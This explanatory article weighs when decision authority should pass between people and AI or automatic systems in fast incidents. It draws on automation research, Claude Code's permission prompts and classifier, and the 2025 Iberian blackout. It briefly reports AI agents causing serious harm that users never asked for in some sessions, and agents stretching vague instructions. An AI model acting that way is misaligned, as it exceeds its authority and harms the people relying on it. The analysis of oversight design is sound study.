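# When decision authority should shift between humans and AI in fast-moving incidents

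## Authority, time and control in an incident

Power grids, stock exchanges, hospital computer networks and aircraft all run partly under automatic control, with people on hand to deal with what the automation cannot. When something goes wrong, a person or a machine has to choose the next action, sometimes within seconds. Engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about which of these choices to leave to machines. AI agents, programs that carry out extended tasks on a user's behalf, have reopened the argument because they can do work that nobody could set out in advance as a fixed procedure.

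Decision authority is the right and the technical ability to choose and carry out the next action without anyone else's consent. A technician who is allowed to disconnect a server but lacks the password does not have decision authority over it, and neither does a program that has the password but must wait for approval. A handoff is a transfer of decision authority from one holder to another, in either direction. A takeover is a handoff in which a person resumes control from a machine. A trigger is the condition that causes a handoff, such as a threshold, a deadline, a request or silence.

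### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Suppose intruders get into a hospital's network at night. The hospital's contract with a security firm lets the firm's analyst disconnect any machine, so the analyst has the authority. The hospital's own engineer, asleep at home, has the greater ability to choose well because the engineer knows which server feeds the intensive-care monitors. Software sends the commands to the network equipment, so it has physical control. The hospital's director has responsibility and will answer for the result. An arrangement like this can work well for years, but it works badly when authority goes to someone who cannot choose well, or when responsibility falls on someone who had no power to act.

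A lack of time can create the same gap. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) point out that an operator with full authority and a completely correct understanding of the situation may still fail because the time allowed was too short. They argue that it may be unwise to blame that operator.

Writers on AI disagree about what a person transfers by delegating. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include responsibility and accountability along with authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, defines delegation more narrowly as the transfer of authority to execute a task. The narrower definition suits incidents better because people still have a duty to explain the outcome to patients and regulators, even though authority over a server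 can pass to a program instantly.

### Approval, supervision and delegation

Under human approval, the machine proposes an action but does not take it until a person consents. Under human supervision, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it, which means cancelling or replacing its action without requiring the machine to confirm the change. Under full delegation, the machine acts without anyone watching, though someone may read the log later.

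Scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their scale has ten levels. At level one, the person does the whole job. At the next levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level seven, it acts and then always reports what it did. At level eight it reports only if asked, and at level nine only if it judges that the person should know. At level ten, the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

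Levels five and six are adjacent on the scale, but they lead to opposite outcomes when the human doesn't respond. If the hospital's analyst has stepped out of the room, the intrusion continues at level five, while at level six the server goes offline, whether or not a patient depends on it.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, call the scale canonical but add that authority may also differ between gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and executing it. A hospital could let software read every log without asking but require consent before it disconnects anything, and no single level describes that arrangement. A fixed level also does not describe an incident in which authority moves back and forth. *Human–AI Handovers* (2026), a conceptual paper that offers propositions for testing and no data, notes that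 leadership can shift several times within one decision. It lists three likely results if an organisation never specifies those shifts: people may keep decisions that the machine would make better, they may give decisions away with no condition for getting them back, or neither side may be answerable for a decision.

Vague instructions make the second of these results more likely with AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that agents interpret under-specified requests in ordinary language, which gives them more discretion than older automation had. An agent told to "stop the intrusion" has to work out for itself what it may shut down.

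### Whether a person's decision fits the time

The time budget is the time between the warning and the moment after which action no longer helps. Nuclear regulators have used nearly the same quantity for years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a guide to judging whether plant staff can carry out the manual actions a fire requires. It measures the available time from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody takes it. In that time, staff must examine the data, decide to act, fetch equipment, travel to the right place, do the job and check that it worked. The guide groups the first two steps as diagnosis and the rest as implementation.

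A finer division comes from the Commission's *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2021), a method for estimating how often people fail at such tasks. It splits a response into detection, understanding, decision and execution, and adds coordination between teams. The split rests on an earlier review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of research in psychology and human factors, which arrived at almost the same five functions. For one person at one screen the first four will do, and the condition for leaving the decision with that person is a sum:

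detection + understanding + decision + execution ≤ time budget

When a person must approve the machine's actions, the machine can still shorten the total response time by raising the alarm and by carrying out the action once the person agrees. The person still has to understand the incident and decide what to do, and those steps are no faster.

Two incidents at the imaginary hospital, with invented numbers, show the difference. In one, an intruder is copying patient records and will have them all in 40 minutes. In the other, malicious software is encrypting the shared files and will finish in three minutes. In both, the monitoring software proposes cutting off the affected server and waits for the analyst.

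| Step (invented times) | Records theft | File encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the analyst notices the alert | 2 min | 30 s |
| Understanding: what is happening, and where | 12 min | 4 min |
| Decision, including any call to the wards | 6 min | 1 min |
| Execution by the software | 1 min | 10 s |
| Total | 21 min | 5 min 40 s |
| Time budget | 40 min | 3 min |

The theft leaves enough time for human approval, with 19 minutes to spare. The encryption does not, even though the analyst there works almost four times as fast. Noticing the alert and executing the action take 40 seconds, which leaves 2 minutes 20 seconds to understand the attack and decide what to do, but the analyst needs five minutes for that. The analyst could still click "approve" before the deadline, but without understanding the attack, so the machine's proposal would in effect be the decision. Mirsky and colleagues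 argue more generally that passing a decision up to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

An average response time well within the deadline can also mislead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes a feasible action, which people can complete in the available time, from a reliable one, which different crews complete repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but is little evidence that it is reliable. If the analyst takes twice as long on a bad night and the software still takes one minute, the response to the theft takes 41 minutes and misses the deadline by one minute. The 2021 method therefore gives the time required and the time available a probability distribution each, and calculates the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. If one night in ten at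 the hospital is bad and the 40 minutes available are certain, that chance is 10 per cent.

### Handing over and taking back

When authority passes to software that has been reading the same data all along and already has permission and passwords, the software can start acting within milliseconds of the trigger. It may still choose badly, for example because it lacks the information that a surgeon is using the server. A person who takes over after doing something else first has to find out what is going on.

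Inagaki and Sheridan use a common division of this knowledge, called situation awareness, into three levels: perceiving the critical facts, understanding what they mean for one's goal, and foreseeing what the system will do next. Someone who lacks the facts may not notice that action is needed, someone who misreads them may choose an unsuitable action, and someone who cannot foresee what comes next may miss the right moment to act.

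An operator who takes over from a machine needs time to understand what the process is doing. According to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants and flight decks, experienced operators keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than raw readings. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a machine at once doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information. Experiments on takeover time measure the interval between the request and the person's first deliberate control action. They capture only part of the delay, since people can move a control before they understand the situation.

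Either the person or the machine can start a handoff. When the person starts it, the person stays in command throughout. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that when the machine starts it, the person is out of command for at least a while, which conflicts with the usual principle that humans keep final authority over automation. They still defend such handoffs where safety requires them. In their example, the car in front is slowing sharply and the driver has not braked. A warning delays the response because the driver must interpret it first, and the driver may ignore it. Calculated transfer rules address how to weigh the benefit of letting the machine act against the risk of its own errors.

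A handoff can also leave nobody in charge. Citing research on shared control, Bainbridge writes that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the two will have the same problems as any team without clearly assigned responsibilities. At the hospital, the analyst may believe the software has isolated the server while the software is waiting for the analyst to do it.

### What automation leaves to people

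Bainbridge argues more broadly that the person who takes over is often badly placed to do so. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which tend to be an arbitrary set of hard ones. Because the automation handles ordinary operation, the operator gets no practice and manual skill decays. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect, set the process swinging, and then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last adjustment. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people retain it by using it. Yet a takeover usually happens because something is already wrong and calls for unusual actions. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to leave them less skilled and busier.

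Having people monitor the machine instead of running it does not solve the problem. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If engineers installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. In Bainbridge's view, a person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. This makes human supervision difficult, because it depends on somebody noticing in time that an override is necessary.

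A later experiment supports only part of this argument. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people worked on a changing control task at different levels of automation. When the automation failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the task themselves, much as Bainbridge would predict. But automating the choice between options lowered their workload, improved their situation awareness and slightly raised their performance. Performance was significantly worse when people and the system drew up the options jointly than when either did it alone. The harm therefore depends on which step the machine takes over, and sharing a step is not necessarily a safe compromise.

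The argument is also weaker for incidents that happen often, since Bainbridge concedes that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of practice. A security analyst who investigates alerts all day gets more practice than the operator of a plant that almost never fails, at least until software starts investigating the alerts.

Bainbridge recommends dividing decisions between people and automation according to the time budget, though the paper doesn't use that term. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where there are several minutes to respond, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. Faults that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.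 For faults in between, thoroughly drilled manual responses may give people more time.

### Four positions

Current views on who should decide fall into four groups. The first wants a person to approve every consequential action, however fast the incident. The second would let the machine take actions that people have authorised in advance, within stated limits, while a person supervises. The third would shift authority according to a calculation that weighs the harm from waiting for a person against the harm from the machine's mistakes. The fourth would avoid the handoff and put the system into a safe state, such as a stopped car or a halted market, to limit harm while nobody is deciding.

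Much of the disagreement is about facts. If people can rebuild their understanding quickly, requiring their approval is workable in many more incidents than the encryption example suggests. If handoffs tend to fail during the transfer, the case for pausing is stronger and the case for any scheme that frequently moves authority is weaker. How well AI decides during real incidents determines how wide the limits of pre-authorised action can safely be. It also matters whether anyone can undo a shift of authority and the actions that followed. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. Disconnecting a server falls between the two, because a technician can plug it back in within minutes but cannot recover the readings that an intensive-care monitor missed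 in the meantime.

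## The case for human approval of every consequential action

People who want a human to approve every consequential action want to prevent permanent losses, such as missed intensive-care readings. A consequential action is one that would do serious harm if it were wrong, such as cutting power to a town, deleting a database or firing a missile. They think the AI should wait for approval even if nobody answers.

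### Reasons for requiring consent

Supporters of human approval want a person to choose each consequential action so that someone is accountable for it. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, states this argument fairly in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, though he goes on to reject last-minute human control. If a commander orders the bombing of a building that proves to have been a school, the commander may have to answer for it. If software chose the building instead, blame could fall on the officer who bought the system, the engineer who designed its targeting or the senior leader who authorised its use. Each of them made a general choice long before the strike, without choosing that building.

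Santoro answers that responsibility extends along the whole chain, and that military justice already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the established tests. That may settle whom to punish afterwards, but it doesn't require anyone to review the particular case beforehand, when a refusal could still prevent the strike. The accountability argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that the approver has a real choice. Inagaki and Sheridan doubted that it was wise to blame an operator who had too little time. An inquiry could identify someone who signed off in four seconds, but could hardly conclude that they had made a real choice.

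Supporters also point out that serious incidents are often unlike anything in an AI system's training data. Large blackouts are rare, and attackers deliberately change their methods. An experienced operator can use information the system lacks, for instance that a repair crew is working on a line or that odd readings come from a sensor replaced that morning.

Santoro uses an example to argue the reverse. Intelligence links a threat to a white van, soldiers see one, and they must judge from its movements, timing and distance from known threats whether it is dangerous. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is so new that a model trained on extensive operational data cannot handle it, a single tired person under extreme time pressure is unlikely to do better. This is a good argument where the person and the machine have the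 same information, and Santoro limits it to that case. It is much weaker for the hospital analyst, who can ring the ward and learn that a surgeon is using the server. Novelty is therefore a reason for human approval to the extent that the approver knows something the machine doesn't, or has time to find it out.

The third reason is that some actions cannot be undone. A person who wrongly holds back an action for ten minutes usually causes only a ten-minute delay, whereas a machine that wrongly deletes the only copy of a database causes a permanent loss. But delay can also do permanent damage, as when malicious software is encrypting the hospital's files. Irreversibility is also a narrower reason than accountability, because it justifies asking only about actions that nobody can reverse, while accountability would justify asking about every consequential action.

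### Grid operators, the EU and armed forces

Power companies mostly express this view by describing AI as an aid to control-room operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as giving operators insights and recommendations that help them make faster, better-informed decisions at critical moments. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, takes a similar view. Its working group surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, and identified five mature uses: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid is secure, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images and relieving overloaded lines.

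Marot, Bessa and colleagues in the CIGRE group add a reason unrelated to blame in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. They point to worries about over-reliance on AI in financial markets and warn that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. Bainbridge made much the same point about operators who no longer run the plant. This is a reason for people to keep making decisions, but it doesn't show that they must consent to each action. No grid requires consent to each action, since protective relays have disconnected faulty lines automatically for generations.

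European law comes closer to requiring human approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Most of this is supervision rather than approval, because the system may act first. Article 14 requires approval only for remotely identifying people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

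The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply and in critical digital infrastructure. A recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a program that only fights intrusions would probably fall outside the list. None of these duties applies yet. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, obligations for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Another law firm, VdA, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk AI that is built into products or serves as a product's safety component.

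Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's rule on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves open where and how they exercise that judgement, and, as Santoro notes, it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for every use of force. But Santoro thinks that in practice the directive has encouraged the armed forces to have people exercise their judgement at the moment of action.

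After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what sounded like a stricter rule. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he gives two versions of it: that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The first version would cover even a single drone's choice of target, while the second would cover only the start of a large operation, after which machines might select every target. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who studies each strike for an hour or one who has a few seconds to press a button.

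China's published account is even more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to always keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

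The United States and China had made a more exact commitment two years earlier. In November 2024, the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. That commitment covered a single decision with irreversible effects. Both countries declined to join the declaration at the third international summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

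### When approval becomes a formality

The main objection is that a person can have the right to refuse and almost never use it. Psychologists call the mechanism automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. Commission errors matter most under human approval because the approver's job is to catch bad proposals.

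*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how people respond when a computer aid makes mistakes. Students watched gauges in a simulated flight task while also doing other things. Some had an aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right and visible to everyone. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The students had little at stake, so the figures may not carry over to a control room.

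Experienced reviewers are better at catching AI errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists. All of them could see the X-rays throughout, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the drop.

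AI agents have made this an everyday problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts.

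The 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself show that people approve commands without reading the prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. If three commands in a hundred were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only those three would have the same approval rate. Testing whether people read the prompts requires planting a dangerous command and checking whether they reject it.

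Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated classifier that judges whether each command is safe blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

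Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Answering many prompts tires people, but that explains only part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

The testers in this experiment caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused six of the 116 it let through, so adding the human check to the automatic one would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

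Two things make these results somewhat less convincing. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke, and Anthropic sells the product, which is more useful to customers when it interrupts them less. Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. However, an AI model did the grading, and users had chosen their own settings, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which setting.

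People who tire of prompts also find ways to stop them. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation may believe that people approve each action when its staff have already given much of that authority to the AI, with no trigger for taking it back.

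### Asking less often and showing more

Supporters of approval can accept most of this evidence and still keep the principle if they require approval only for actions that are irreversible or wide in effect. A security analyst who must answer 240 proposals in a night at 20 seconds each spends 80 minutes on them. If only four of the 240 could do lasting or widespread harm, the analyst could spend 20 minutes on each of those four instead. That is slightly more than the 18 minutes the analyst at the imaginary hospital needed to understand the records theft and decide what to do.

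There is some evidence that people respond differently to more significant requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do and why, whereas a single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed all the previous steps. But the rejected plans were not necessarily dangerous, since users may have wanted something else. Anthropic reports no test in which it planted a harmful plan to see whether users noticed.

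Anthropic's design is a version of the narrower rule. The classifier looks for commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest run. It stopped one command that would have killed processes across about two thousand of the company's computing units. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user about each action. That returns authority to a person when the agent is blocked repeatedly, but it relies on the same prompts that the testers handled badly. A user who has just seen three blocks may well be more alert than the testers were, though the experiment didn't test that. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves.

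If only consequential actions need human approval, something must first decide which actions are consequential. A consequential action misclassified as minor will go ahead without approval. Small actions can also add up. A technician can reconnect one server in minutes, but a program that disconnects twenty, one at a time, can shut down a hospital without any single step seeming consequential. A workable rule would have to count the total effect of recent actions as well as the size of the next one.

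The second part of the reply concerns what the approver sees. Showing only "Isolate server 14?" and two buttons encourages the approver to say yes. A better request would list the files that have changed, the account that changed them and the wards that depend on the server. It would also offer other options, such as suspending the account or cutting only the server's internet connection, and estimate the harm from waiting another five minutes. The approver could then disagree without having to think of an alternative on the spot.

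The mammography results suggest that this isn't enough, since the radiologists had all the evidence on the screen and many still followed the wrong suggestion. One remedy is to have the person review the evidence and record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. There is time for this in the theft but not in the encryption. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people did worse when they drafted options jointly with the system, so a complete list of alternatives from the machine may serve the approver better than a partial one that the approver has to finish.

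### Approval with seconds left

All of these improvements take minutes. An approver who has only a few seconds and the machine's own display cannot tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose 90 of a machine's 100 proposals are right and 10 are wrong. An approver who rejects one in ten will on average stop nine good actions and one bad one. However many the approver rejects, on average 90 per cent of the actions that go ahead will still be right, and all of them will happen later than they would have without approval.

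Santoro concludes that people should decide earlier, when there is time for judgement. How many missed threats to accept for each wrongful attack is a question of doctrine and law, and operators under fire will not answer it consistently. People should settle it when they design the system, then monitor the system's overall behaviour for signs of drift or failure and step in if they see any. This approach depends on the designers having foreseen the kind of incident that occurs, which supporters of approval doubt.

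Approval given within seconds can still have some benefits. It limits the pace, because a machine that needs approval for each action cannot take a thousand actions before anyone notices the first. It also lets the approver use knowledge from before the alarm, such as that a transplant is taking place tonight, although this counts as independent information, which the approver may not have. The approver might also spot an absurd proposal at a glance, but the testers who approved clearly dangerous commands show that this is unreliable.

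The most dependable effect of requiring human approval is that no consequential action happens without it. Whether that is a benefit depends on what happens during the wait. A needless delay in a nuclear launch could be terrible, but a mistaken launch would be worse and irreversible, so a human veto is worth keeping even if the person holding it knows little more than the machine. In the hospital file-encryption attack, the analyst cannot understand what is happening in time, so waiting for informed approval means losing the files.

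## The case for letting machines act first within set limits

People can still decide what happens in a three-minute attack if they decide before it starts. The hospital's director, engineer and ward managers could agree that the monitoring software may disconnect any file server on which it detects rapid encryption, up to a limit of three servers an hour, but never the ones behind the intensive-care monitors. In an attack, the software would act within seconds and the analyst would learn of it afterwards. Disconnecting a server would then be a pre-authorised action, which is one that people have given a machine permission in advance to take without asking, within stated limits.

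This view can hold even if the machine's judgement is no better than the analyst's, because the people who set the limits had a whole afternoon and could ask the wards, while the analyst has 2 minutes 20 seconds. But those people knew nothing about the particular attack, so the view is most convincing where incidents are similar enough for a rule written beforehand to fit.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss defence against hypersonic missiles. They generally want operators to consent to each action, because that keeps them engaged in the decision, but they make an exception when almost no time is left. They worry that the automation used in those cases may be "brittle", meaning that it copes until it fails without warning. In their example, an unmanned boat holds its position by running its engine harder, perhaps because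 the current is strong or seaweed has fouled the propeller. They want the automation to alert the operator early that it is compensating, and to do less on its own as conditions get worse. Bainbridge had the same concern about automatic control that hides a growing fault.

### Relays, load shedding and fighter aircraft

Protective relays on power grids take pre-authorised actions. Each one measures current or voltage and disconnects equipment when the reading passes a set value. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) describes the logic of an overvoltage relay. When the voltage reaches the pickup level, for example 10 per cent above normal, a timer starts. If the voltage falls below a reset level before the timer runs out, the timer returns to zero. Otherwise the relay trips, disconnecting the plant. An engineer chose both levels and the delay, perhaps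 years earlier. The delays in the study run from zero to one second, so nobody could approve each trip individually.

Automatic load shedding is harsher because it cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. When generation suddenly falls short, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below normal (50 hertz in Europe). Each time the frequency falls past another threshold, relays disconnect another block of customers, in an order that people decided in advance. Stock exchanges halt trading and security software isolates infected computers on the same principle.

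Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014, shows how to choose when a machine should step in. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. As long as that escape path clears the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is diving steeply towards a mountain. When the margin is about to run out, the system flies the escape path and then returns control to the pilot, who can override it throughout.

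By that moment, a pilot who was going to pull up would already have begun to do so. Because it triggers so late, the system rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and mostly acts when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out in a turn. A mistaken activation normally causes only a few seconds of unwanted maneuvering. A relay that trips by mistake may be just as easy to reset, but until then it changes conditions for every other plant nearby.

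### The Iberian blackout, second by second

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed and more than 50 million people lost power, some for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing on the report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the first of its kind because the underlying problem was excessive voltage.

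Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines produce more than they absorb when they carry little current. The sequence below combines the panel's briefing with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the panel's earlier factual report.

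| Time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation, with power swinging back and forth across the grid | Operators connected lines, cut exports and changed the setting of a cable link to France |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage began to rise as large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW | Plant controllers followed fixed settings |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW | Overvoltage relay |
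| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces supplying 928 MW disconnected | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Automatic load shedding |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnected | Line protection |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stopped | Last connection lost |

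The operators' measures against the oscillations worked, but they raised the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power, and because exports were lower, the lines carried less current and absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary by British energy researchers, points out that the measures against the oscillations had been set in advance. The people who carried them out were following a plan written for a different problem.

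Then the renewable plants made the voltage rise faster. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they generated, regardless of voltage. When they cut their output at 12:32, they absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate that a 500 MW cut in such output adds about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of unwanted reactive power. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 MVAr when it tripped.

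Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage at the plants still running and brought their relays closer to tripping. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second after that. Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism 22 seconds after the Granada trip.

The order of events within those seconds is partly uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that many clocks were not synchronised closely enough to establish the exact sequence. Some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel couldn't determine why their plants had disconnected.

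### Reactors that needed a manual decision

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but somebody had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it in. The final report concludes that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

Albustami and colleagues assume in their simulations that manually switched reactors take 30 seconds to act. An operator who responded to the Granada trip at that speed would have connected a reactor eight seconds after the two countries began to lose synchronism. An operator who started at 12:32:00 would have had 57 seconds before the first large trip, but had little reason to start then because the voltage had only just settled within the normal European range.

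This is the best evidence in the incident for letting machines act first. The equipment was there and could easily be disconnected again, but it stayed idle because connecting it required a human decision. Power Magazine lists automatic control of shunt reactors among the panel's recommendations. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation, to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. Either way, the recommendations are voluntary.

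Other countries already do this. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American research institute, reports that the French grid operator switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds, and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid held and no customer lost power.

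Switching reactors automatically might still not have prevented the blackout in Spain. A reactor is either connected or not, and the panel found that in the last 38 seconds only equipment that continuously adjusts to the voltage could have limited the rise. Automatic switching would probably have helped most in the minute before the Granada trip, by leaving the plants' relays further from their limits.

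People also had much more than a minute to respond, because the voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI notes that overvoltage protection disconnected some large customers at around that time. In recorded calls, grid operators discussed a shortage of power stations in the south that could control voltage, and said the market's price ranking of plants was an obstacle to getting more. We can't tell from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to start a plant outside that ranking. If they thought they weren't, the problem was unclear decision authority, which faster switching would not have solved.

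EPRI also criticises how operators used their authority. They made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and in one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines. Programs that check whether a grid could survive the next fault typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch this quickly can leave a grid in a condition that nobody has checked. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's work and provided much of its data. Both have an interest in shifting attention to the grid operator, because the panel also criticised conventional power stations for controlling voltage poorly. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, told Enlit that it did not fail and that the report identified no breach on its part.

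### How automatic protection spread the failure

The reactor example supports the case for automation, but the generators complicate it. Machines carried out nearly every step of the collapse after 12:32:57 without human approval, and the relays that disconnected the plants helped turn a local problem into a blackout.

Many of the limits were badly chosen. According to Power Magazine, the panel found that some plants had set their overvoltage relays below the level the rules required, and some had no delay to let a brief rise pass. Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At 435 kV, the grid was therefore still within its permitted range, but some generators could disconnect if the voltage rose any further and the rest could after a rise of 5 kV.

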